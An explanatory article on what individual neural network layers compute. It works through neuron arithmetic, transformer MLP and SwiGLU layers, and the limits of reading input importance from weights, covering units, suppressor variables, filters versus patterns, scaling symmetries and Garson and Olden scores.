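# Interpreting what individual neural network layers compute: weights, activations and their limits

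## What does a single layer calculate?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. The input might hold the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a numerical code for a word. The output might hold a score for every object the photograph could show, or for every word that could come next. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. Interpretability researchers then try to work out what the trained numbers do. A single layer is a sensible place to start because its arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper.

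### One neuron by hand

A layer consists of neurons, or units. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron takes in every number that enters the layer and outputs one number. The neuron multiplies each input by a *weight*, a number learned in training, and adds up the products. It then adds a *bias*, another learned number, which does not depend on the input. The result is the *pre-activation*. A fixed function, the *nonlinearity*, turns the pre-activation into the *activation*, the number the neuron outputs. One common nonlinearity is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged.

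Multiplying two lists pair by pair and adding the products gives their *dot product*, written w · x. The neuron computes ReLU(w · x + b), where w is its list of weights, x the inputs and b the bias.

A neuron has weights (0.5, −1, 4), a bias of −1 and inputs (2, 1, 0.5). Its third input then drops to 0.1.

| | Weight | Contribution, third input 0.5 | Contribution, third input 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
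| First input (2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second input (1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third input | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bias | | −1 | −1 |
| Pre-activation | | 1 | −0.6 |
| Activation after ReLU | | 1 | 0 |

An input's *contribution* to the sum is its weight times its value. In the first case, the third input is the smallest of the three but makes the largest contribution, because its weight is 4. The second input has a negative weight, so raising it lowers the sum. The bias acts as a threshold here, because the neuron produces a nonzero output only when the three contributions total more than 1.

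The third contribution fell from 2 to 0.4 while its weight stayed at 4, so the row (0.5, −1, 4) alone does not show how much each input matters. Treating the row as if it did is an *importance reading*.

The activation also carries less information than the inputs. ReLU turns sums of −0.6 and −60 both into zero. Even above zero, many inputs give the same result. For example, (4, 2, 0.5) gives 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 1, the same as (2, 1, 0.5). An interactive demonstration on Dartmouth's mathematics site shows the geometry behind this, using a smoother nonlinearity. With two inputs, the points where the pre-activation is zero form a line, and the neuron responds differently on each side of it. Moving the input parallel to the line doesn't change the neuron's output. With three inputs, the line becomes a plane, and the step from (2, 1, 0.5) to (4, 2, 0.5) runs parallel to it.

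### Rows and columns

A layer does this for all its neurons at once. Stack their lists of weights, one row per neuron, and the result is a table, the weight matrix W. The layer's pre-activations are then Wx + b, with one bias per neuron, and a layer that computes just this is a *linear layer*. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a case with three inputs, three neurons and no biases:

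| | Input 1 (0.2) | Input 2 (0.4) | Input 3 (0.6) | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.34 | −0.02 | 1.01 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Neuron 2 | −1.22 | −0.03 | 3.05 | 1.574 | 1.574 |
| Neuron 3 | −3.33 | −4.50 | −0.92 | −3.018 | 0 |

Each row holds the weights that one neuron applies to the inputs. Neuron 3 has only negative weights, so no mixture of positive inputs can switch it on. Each column shows how one input affects every neuron. The third column is (1.01, 3.05, −0.92), so a positive third input raises the sums of the first two neurons and lowers that of the last. Multiplying each column by its input and adding the three scaled columns gives the same sums, 0.666, 1.574 and −3.018, because only the order of the additions differs.

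Rows are easiest to picture when the inputs are pixels. The online book ml4a describes a network that connects the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit directly to ten output neurons, one for each digit. The row for the digit 0, arranged as a 28-by-28 image with high weights white and low weights black, looks like a blurry 0. The centre is dark because zeros have a hole there and most other digits have ink. A column of the same matrix has only ten numbers, which are one pixel's weights for the ten digits.

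Two differences in usage can confuse a newcomer. Some papers, such as Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), put the input first and write xW, which swaps the roles of W's rows and columns. In convolutional networks, which are common for images, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the whole picture and produces a map of values instead of a single number. Feucht and Bau count the whole filter as one neuron, while some researchers use "neuron" only for the filter at one position.

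Without the nonlinearity, there would be little point in having more than one layer. If the output of one linear layer goes directly into another, the result is W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. This equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single linear layer with different weights and biases. ReLU prevents the two layers from merging this way because whether a neuron passes its sum on or outputs zero depends on the input.

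### What stays fixed and what changes

Weights and biases stay the same once training ends, and anyone who has the file that stores them can inspect them without running the network. The network computes activations for each input, so all of them may change when it receives a different photograph or sentence.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give two reasons for working from weights rather than activations: studying activations requires choosing data, which can bias the findings, and running the model on that data, which can take a lot of compute. The drawback is that weights don't show what inputs a neuron usually receives. In the worked example, the neuron's row of weights doesn't show whether its third input is usually 0.5 or 0.1, and the neuron does different things at those two values.

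### Layers inside a transformer

Much of the recent work on interpreting layers concerns the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to these numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

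Layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information from one token's position to another. The layer after it, the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately, and it is here that the neurons are. In the field's jargon a layer "reads" from the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result back in. One pair of layers therefore does this:

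new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation and biases out of their equations. Layer normalisation, which transformers usually apply, rescales the stream before each layer. Most of this step can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor still varies with the input. Biases are easier to handle, because the bias of −1 for the neuron in the worked example is equivalent to a weight of −1 on a fourth input that always equals 1.

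An MLP in its original form has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them:

MLP(x) = W_out ReLU(W_in x)

The first matrix expands the state and the second shrinks it again. In the model that Shazeer used for testing, the stream had 768 dimensions and each MLP had 3,072 neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe this fourfold ratio as typical. Each matrix holds 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.4 million. Together the two matrices hold about 4.7 million fixed weights, while a single token produces 3,072 activations in that layer.

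A neuron in an MLP has a row of W_in, which determines when it is active, and a column of W_out, which determines what it adds to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes what the neuron adds as its activation times one fixed vector. The input therefore changes only the amount added, because the vector's proportions were set in training. Suppose the worked neuron's output column were (3, 0, −2). On the first set of inputs its activation is 1, so it adds (3, 0, −2) to the stream. An activation of 2 would add (6, 0, −4), and on the second set of inputs it adds nothing.

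*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that "what the layer puts out" can mean. The *MLP activations* are the numbers after the nonlinearity, one per neuron (3,072 in Shazeer's case). The *MLP output* is the 768 numbers that W_out produces by mixing those activations.

### The gated variant

Many current models use a different MLP, in which each neuron computes two sums and multiplies them. Shazeer tried several versions. The one with the widest use is SwiGLU:

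MLP(x) = W_out (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x))

The sign ⊙ means that each entry of one list is multiplied by the matching entry of the other. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. GEGLU, a close variant, replaces Swish with GELU, another smooth function.

There are now three matrices, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number of weights the same. The gated versions predicted missing text better, lowering log-perplexity from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. A version with no curve on either sum reached 1.648, because multiplying two sums is already nonlinear. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons poorly understood. Model families including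 PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen have adopted SwiGLU anyway, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

Gating makes neurons harder to interpret. A gated neuron has two rows of incoming weights instead of a plain neuron's one, and its activation can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that the weighted sum from each row can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations, and that a neuron may do quite different things in each.

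For example, the worked neuron can use its old row and bias for the gate and gain a second row, (−1, 0, 1), with no bias. On the inputs (2, 1, 0.5), the gate's sum is 1, which Swish turns into 0.73, and the second sum is −1.5. The activation is the product of 0.73 and −1.5, about −1.10, so the neuron subtracts 1.10 times its output column from the stream. Lowering the third input to 0.1, which switched the plain neuron off, changes the gate's sum to −0.6, which Swish turns into −0.21, and the second sum to −1.9. The activation's sign reverses, to about +0.40, and the neuron adds 0.40 times its column to the stream.

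Contributions are also less simple in a gated neuron than in a plain one, where they and the bias add up to the pre-activation. Each input to a gated neuron enters two sums, and its effect through one depends on the size of the other. If the gate's output is zero, the second row of weights has no effect.

### Features, directions and two common tools

Numbers like these are interesting because they may represent properties of the input, such as a passage being in German. A property that the network represents is called a *feature*, and it may correspond to a single neuron or to a pattern across many neurons.

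A pattern of activations across neurons is a *direction*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a network of three neurons, where each neuron is one axis of a three-dimensional space. If the network's activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over various texts about cats, the arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate for the "cat" direction. A researcher can measure how far a new state points the same way by taking its dot product with the arrow, the same operation a neuron performs on its inputs.

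The *neuron basis* describes a layer's state with one number per neuron, rather than with coordinates along some other set of directions. Inside an MLP these axes are special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior.

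Special axes are not necessarily meaningful. A network might store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular (*superposition*), and a single neuron would then help represent several features. Partly for this reason, few of today's interpretability tools work with neurons, as Shone and Dunlap observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026).

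The best-known alternative is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned list. Its first half is an ordinary layer with weights, biases and usually ReLU. Its second half rebuilds the original activations by adding up columns of its weight matrix, one for each active feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

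*Ablation* means removing part of the network, or fixing its value, to see how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier with a unit that responds to snow. Setting that unit to zero cut the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen language model's expert layers (MLPs of which only some run for any given token), and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

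The replacement value affects the result. Zero is the simplest choice, but Arora and colleagues warn that it may put the network in a state unlike any it normally enters, and their main tests use each neuron's average activation instead. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on every input, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on, while setting it to 5 removes only the small variations between inputs.

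## When does a large weight mean an important input?

In an importance reading, people rank a neuron's inputs by the absolute value of their weights and interpret each weight's sign as the direction of that input's effect. This reading is most tempting when they already know what each input stands for, such as a pixel, a blood test result or the speed of a car.

The digit classifier that ml4a describes is close to an ideal case because all its inputs measure brightness on the same scale and its outputs have names. ml4a also describes a network of this kind trained on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The rows of weights for most of these classes look like blurs, but those for airplanes and ships are mostly blue around the edges. Blue at the edges raises the airplane score, but the blue is sky, so those weights reflect where people photograph airplanes more than what airplanes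 look like. An input can therefore affect an output's score without being part of the object that the output names.

### Units

In CartPole, a standard control exercise, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, reports a controller that adds up four measurements:

s = 1.0x + 1.7x′ + 19θ + 3.5θ′

Here x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle in radians, and x′ and θ′ are the rates at which they change. The sign of s determines which way to push. A network built on this rule kept the pole up for the maximum 500 steps in all 100 test episodes.

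The angle's weight is 19 and the position's is 1.0, but the two inputs have different ranges. An episode ends once the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts by about 0.21 radians (12 degrees). Within those limits, the angle contributes at most 19 × 0.21, or about 4.0, and the position at most 1.0 × 2.4 = 2.4, so the angle's largest contribution is only about 1.7 times the position's. If the angle were measured in degrees, a weight of 0.33, a third of the position's, would make the controller push exactly as before.

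The largest possible contribution doesn't settle which input matters most either, because a good controller keeps the pole nearly upright. If the angle stays within 0.02 radians while the cart drifts by 1, the angle contributes at most 0.38 and the position contributes up to 1. The exercise sets no limits on the two rates of change, so we can't bound their contributions without recording some runs.

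In MountainCar, another exercise of this kind, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. In a network that Kundu trained on it, the car's velocity has weights as large as 17, while no other input has a weight above 0.8. Velocity never leaves the range ±0.07, so it can contribute at most 17 × 0.07 = 1.19 to any neuron's sum. The car's position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, so a weight of 0.8 on it could contribute as much as 0.96. Velocity's largest contribution is therefore only about a quarter larger than position's, even though a weight of 17 is about 21 times as large as a weight of 0.8.

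Large weights like these indicate an input's scale better than its importance, because training compensates for small input values with large weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows this for logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single neuron that separates two classes. Multiplying an input's values by 1,000 shrinks its weight by the same factor.

The usual remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation before training, or to multiply each weight by that standard deviation afterwards. Either step makes the numbers comparable, but they then depend on the dataset as well as the weights. If the car's velocity varies more in a new set of recordings, it becomes more important by this measure even though no weight has changed.

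### Three numbers for one input

Even with sensible units, an input's importance could be measured in at least three ways: by its weight, by its weight times its value, or by its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The neuron from the earlier example has weights (0.5, −1, 4), a bias of −1 and inputs (2, 1, 0.5). Suppose that its inputs average (2, 2, 0.4) over many examples.

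| | Weight | Weight × input | Weight × (input − average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input (2, average 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second input (1, average 2) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Third input (0.5, average 0.4) | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The last column adds up to 1.4, which is how far the pre-activation of 1 is above its average of −0.4. The pre-activation is higher than usual mainly because the input with the negative weight is lower than usual.

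The digit classifier has the same problem with the hole in a 0. The blank centre is good evidence for a 0, but a pixel there has a value of zero, so its weight times its value is zero whatever the weight is. Multiplying the weight by the pixel's deviation from its average brightness captures this evidence. If the weight is −2 and the average brightness is 0.4, the pixel contributes −2 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.8.

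Weight times value also depends on where the input's scale places zero. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on temperature. At 20 °C, the temperature contributes 2. In kelvin it is about 293 and contributes 29.3, and lowering the bias by 27.3 keeps the neuron's sum the same. If the average temperature is 18 °C, the 2-degree deviation from that average contributes 0.2 on either scale.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives a more principled argument for using an input's deviation from its average. To apply it to a neuron, we reveal the inputs one at a time, with the unknown ones set to their averages, and credit each input with the change in the sum when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In a linear layer, revealing an input always changes the sum by its weight times its deviation, so the order makes no difference. Wilming,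 Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, get weight times input from this calculation because both inputs in their example average zero.

Replacing inputs with their averages is harmless if the inputs are independent. If they are correlated, knowing one input changes what to expect of the others, and choosing a different baseline is not enough to fix the resulting problems.

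### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers often train a linear classifier on recordings from many electrodes and then look for the electrodes with large weights, hoping to learn where in the brain something happens. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this can fail, starting with two recordings:

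x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. If we judged importance by the size of the weights, the two recordings would be equally important. But x₂ contains only the heartbeat, so on its own it tells us nothing about s. Its weight is large because subtracting x₂ removes the heartbeat from x₁.

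Haufe and colleagues call the row of weights a *filter*, since it extracts a signal from the inputs. They contrast it with a *pattern*, which lists how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each input. A filter w computes the signal from the inputs, ŝ = w · x. A pattern a describes the inputs in terms of the signal, x = aŝ + noise, where the noise is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of each input with ŝ removes the noise term and leaves

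aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

For all the inputs at once, this is a = Σw / Var(ŝ), where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The entries of Σw are 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Since ŝ has a variance of 1, the pattern is (1, 0), even though the filter is (1, −1).

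If the same weights are applied to two independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, the pattern becomes (0.5, −0.5), and both inputs are informative. The row of weights is identical to the one in the heartbeat case, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that weights that cancel noise in one dataset would combine separate pieces of evidence in another.

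When inputs are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the weight times that input's variance, divided by the variance of ŝ. The filter and pattern then have the same signs and zeros, and they are proportional if the input variances are equal. When inputs are correlated, a weight can overstate or understate how strongly its input reflects the signal. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both exact copies of s, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all compute s, and all have the pattern (1, 1). An input can therefore have a zero or negative weight even if it is a perfect copy of the signal.

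An uninformative input can even have the largest weight. Haufe and colleagues construct a case where two classes differ only in x₁, which averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, and the noise in x₁ and x₂ is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio (1, 2), so x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ does not change the difference between the classes, but it reduces the variance of the noise from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the true class rises from 0.83 for x₁ alone to 0.92, although the correlation for x₂ alone is only 0.04. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

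The size of the distortion depends on the data. In the two-input problem that Wilming and colleagues analyse, the uninformative input's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative input's weight, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative and uninformative inputs. If the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 0.1, the uninformative input's weight is a tenth as large in magnitude as the informative input's. If the correlation is 0.5 and the informative input's noise has four times the standard deviation, the uninformative input's weight is twice as large.

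Haufe and colleagues also tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 with no penalty on large weights, and at 0.65 and 0.76 with two kinds of penalty. After conversion, the correlations were 0.96 to 0.99. Even with the penalty that pushes most weights to zero, the row still had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the disturbance. Some brain-imaging work now includes the conversion. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, multiplies its classifiers' weights by the covariance matrix before interpreting any connection between brain regions.

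The conversion shows where the extracted signal appears, so if the classifier extracts the signal badly, leftover noise ends up in the pattern too. The conversion also requires data, which reading importance from the weights alone was supposed to avoid.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a *suppressor variable*. It is not informative itself, but it improves a prediction by removing noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age in healthy people too, so a good model corrects for age by giving it a weight.

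Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, put numbers on a similar case. A patient has breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. A neuron with weights of 1 on G and −0.4 on C computes 85 + 40Y + U, which is free of the breakfast. Someone who took the weights as a list of risk factors would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The actual reason for the negative weight is that a big breakfast explains away a high reading.

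The version of ordinary Shapley values that accounts for correlations also gives carbohydrate a negative score here. Martin and Haufe remove this negative score by calculating what would happen if someone set the other inputs to given values instead of merely observing them. This calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which. The data alone cannot determine that diagram, so a negative weight on a food could mean that the food is a suppressor or that it really benefits health.

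Importance scores designed for deeper networks often have the same problem, because many of them reduce to the weights when the network is a single linear layer. Wilming and colleagues derived the results of a range of popular scores for their two-input problem and found that most gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The methods that gave it zero, including patterns, all used the correlations in the data, but a Shapley value based on those correlations still gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

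Decorrelating the inputs before training can make importance scores more accurate, but not consistently. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five decorrelating transformations with 16 importance scores on small images of T and L shapes against a noisy background. Three of the transformations raised the scores' average accuracy almost to its level on uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied a lot between scores and between networks. In their theoretical analysis of two inputs, only one transformation, partial regression, gave the suppressor a weight of zero, but it was one of the two weakest in the image tests.

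Partial regression replaces each input with the part that the other inputs cannot predict. In the heartbeat example, that part of x₁ is x₁ − x₂ = s, so the neuron needs only the weights (1, 0). The subtraction still happens, but in the preprocessing rather than in the weights, and the new "first input" is a mixture of the two old ones.

A defender of the importance reading could reply that x₂ is important to the network, because setting it to zero changes the output from s to s + d and makes the prediction worse. That is true, and the weight of −1 is the right answer to a question about the network's arithmetic. But the critics are asking about the world, such as which electrode picks up the signal or which habit affects the disease. They count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the thing predicted.

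Martin and Haufe point out that that definition is too narrow for some purposes, because inputs can be informative together even when none is informative alone. For example, whether two fair coin flips match is independent of either flip alone but fully determined by both.

The claim that a network "uses" an input can be ambiguous. If the heart beats harder, x₁ and x₂ rise equally and the output x₁ − x₂ does not change. If an experimenter raises x₂ alone, the output falls by the same amount. In an audit, a large weight on age in a hiring model does not show whether the model is favouring one age group or removing the effect of age from some other input.

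### Filters inside a network

The inputs to a hidden layer are activations of earlier layers, and we have no reason to expect them to be uncorrelated. Pahde and colleagues tested how much this matters in image classifiers. They added known features to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin, and compared each layer's activations with and without the feature to find its true direction. They then estimated that direction from the weights of a linear classifier and, separately, from the pattern, which for a yes-or-no feature is the difference between two average activations.

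In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were. The weights were better at telling the two sets of images apart, which they had been trained to do. The neurons with the largest entries in the timestamp pattern responded to the timestamp, but some of the neurons with the largest classifier weights responded to unrelated things.

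Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found a similar gap in two language models. They recorded internal states while each model reasoned in writing, then copied each state into a run in which the model answered immediately. Linear classifiers predicted from a state whether copying it would lead to the right answer, with scores averaging 0.84 and 0.80 across tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

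Across 150 such classifiers, however, the median cosine similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the weights are related to the pattern but approximate it poorly. The pattern had a similarity of 0.99 with the difference between the average states of the two classes.

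A neuron inside the network has the same form as the classifiers that researchers added. Its incoming row of weights is a filter. Some of those weights may respond to a feature, and others may cancel features that tend to occur with it. In a sparse autoencoder, the rows of the encoder are filters, and the columns of the decoder are closer to patterns.

### Scales that the function leaves open

Even if every input were independent and in standard units, a large weight would still not necessarily mean an important input. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number: ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). So multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

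The example neuron's row would become (5, −10, 40), with a bias of −10. On the inputs (2, 1, 0.5), its activation would be 10 instead of 1. Its output column would shrink from (3, 0, −2) to (0.3, 0, −0.2), so the neuron would still add (3, 0, −2) to the stream. This change preserves the proportions within the row but not comparisons between neurons. Someone searching the layer for its largest weight would find a 40 in one version and a 4 in the other. The product of an incoming and an outgoing weight is safer to compare because it stays the same: 4 × 3 and 40 × 0.3 are both 12.

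In practice, the scale of a neuron's weights often depends on how the network was trained. Many training methods penalise the squares of the weights, which favours neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are of similar overall size. The scale then reflects the penalty rather than what the neuron computes.

Smooth nonlinearities do not allow this exact trade. Swish(10) is about 10, while 10 × Swish(1) is 7.3, so the gate row of a SwiGLU neuron has a definite scale. The neuron's other row does not, because its sum multiplies the gate's output. That row can be 10 times larger if the output column is 10 times smaller, and its signs can be flipped if the output column's signs are flipped too. The row (−1, 0, 1) could just as well be (1, 0, −1), so a positive weight there does not by itself mean that an input counts in favour of anything.

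When a classifier picks the highest score, only the differences between the final layer's rows of weights affect the decision. In the digit classifier, adding 5 to one pixel's weight in all ten rows raises all ten scores equally whenever that pixel is bright, so the same digit still has the highest score.

Normalisation can also distort the proportions within a single row. In a transformer, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers in the stream, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. The next layer then multiplies the result by its weights, so the effective weight on each dimension is the gain times the weight. If a neuron has weights of 2 and 0.5 on two dimensions whose gains are 0.1 and 4, the effective weights are 0.2 and 2. The dimension with the smaller weight therefore has the larger effective weight.

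A network with weights of 0.2 and 2 and gains of 1 would compute the same thing, so the split between weight and gain is arbitrary. Researchers therefore *fold* the gains into the weights before comparing entries, by multiplying each column of the weight matrix by the matching gain. If the normalisation also adds a learned offset to each dimension, they fold that into the bias.

Even after folding, the size of a weight can be misleading. Layer normalisation subtracts the average, so the numbers sum to zero before the gains apply. Adding the same amount to every folded weight in a row therefore has no effect, and (5.1, 5, 4.9) is equivalent to (0.1, 0, −0.1). Some models use a variant that skips the subtraction, and in those models the same change to the weights can change the output. The division by the standard deviation stays outside the weights, but it scales all of a row's contributions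 by the same factor.

### Sensitivity, with all else fixed

Even without these conditions, if one input to a layer rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the neuron's pre-activation changes by exactly that input's weight. The weight is the partial derivative of the pre-activation with respect to that input. This holds at every point and for any dataset, however correlated the inputs are. An input with a weight of zero has no direct effect on the pre-activation.

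The ratio of two weights in the same row is then the amount one input must change to have the same effect on the output as a one-unit change in the other. In the CartPole controller, an extra 0.01 radians of tilt changes s by 0.19, as does moving the cart by 0.19. This equivalence holds in any units, provided that the weights and the measurements use the same ones.

A weight gives the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, but inputs can change together. In the diabetes example, the weight of −0.4 is the effect of raising the recorded carbohydrate by 1 without changing the glucose reading. A patient who actually ate 10 units more would also have a glucose reading 4 points higher. The higher reading would add 4 to the neuron's sum and the extra carbohydrate would subtract 4, so the sum would not change.

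The weight also measures an input's effect on the neuron's sum, not on its output. With inputs of (2, 1, 0.5), raising the third input by 0.1 increases the example neuron's sum from 1 to 1.4, and its activation rises too. With inputs of (2, 1, 0.1), the same change increases the sum from −0.6 to −0.2, which is still negative, so the activation stays at zero.

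## Can weights be read beyond the first layer?

In a network with several layers, an input can affect the output through many neurons at once, and the other inputs help determine which of those neurons are active. A network that computes XOR ("exclusive or") is a small example. Its output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

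output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both hidden neurons have the same input weights, (1, 1), but different biases. Switching on either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1. But if we score an input's effect by multiplying the weights along each path from it to the output and adding up the products, both inputs score −1. Each gets 1 × 1 = 1 through h₁ and 1 × (−2) = −2 through h₂.

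The path score of −1 is the correct slope when both hidden neurons are active, which happens when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. Between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active and the slope is +1. Multiplying along paths ignores the ReLUs, so it treats every neuron as always active. It also ignores the biases. If h₂ had a bias of −10, it would never be active for these inputs, and increasing either input would always increase the output, but the path scores would still be −1.

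### Garson's and Olden's scores

Researchers in fields such as ecology and hydrology have long used path scores to learn which measurements matter in the small networks they train. Garson proposed one of the best-known scores in 1991. For each hidden neuron, we divide the absolute value of each incoming weight by the total of those absolute values, which gives each input a share. We then multiply the shares by the absolute value of the neuron's outgoing weight, add up each input's results over all the neurons, and convert the totals to percentages. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives the formula in this form.

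*Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, by Kingston, Maier and Lambert, uses another version that multiplies the incoming and outgoing weights before computing the shares, so the outgoing weight cancels. Suppose one neuron has incoming weights (3, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0.1, while another has incoming weights (1, 3) and an outgoing weight of 10. The first version gives the second input about 75% of the importance. Kingston et al.'s version gives each input 50%, even though the second neuron's outgoing weight is a hundred times as large.

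Olden and Jackson's 2002 alternative keeps the signs and adds up the products, as in the XOR calculation above. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested it against other methods in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. An earlier comparison had used real data, for which nobody knew the true ranking of the inputs, so they simulated data with relationships they had defined. The signed score's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, while the other methods' averages ranged from 0.28 for Garson's score, the most common in ecology, to 0.74.

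In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) criticised the design of earlier comparisons and got the opposite result. Garson's score was better than the signed one in every simulated sample.

Such results can depend on the relationships in the simulated data, because the two scores fail on different functions. A network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs the absolute value of x, which depends only on x. Garson's score correctly assigns all importance to x, but the signed score adds 1 × 1 and −1 × 1 and gets zero. If the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the output is always zero, so the signed score of zero is correct, but Garson's score still assigns all importance to x.

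Kingston and colleagues found the more practical problem that irrelevant inputs can get the largest scores. They generated a series in which each value was 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus noise. A network with only those three inputs and no hidden neurons had weights of 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555, close to the true ones. Another network had the last 15 values as inputs and two hidden neurons. Its largest signed scores, about 3.5 each, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which are not in the formula. The two networks had almost the same prediction error, 0.544 and 0.542, and their outputs nearly coincided when plotted. If those two inputs had moved the output by 3.5 times their own changes, the predictions would have been terrible, so the nonlinearity presumably flattened most of their effect.

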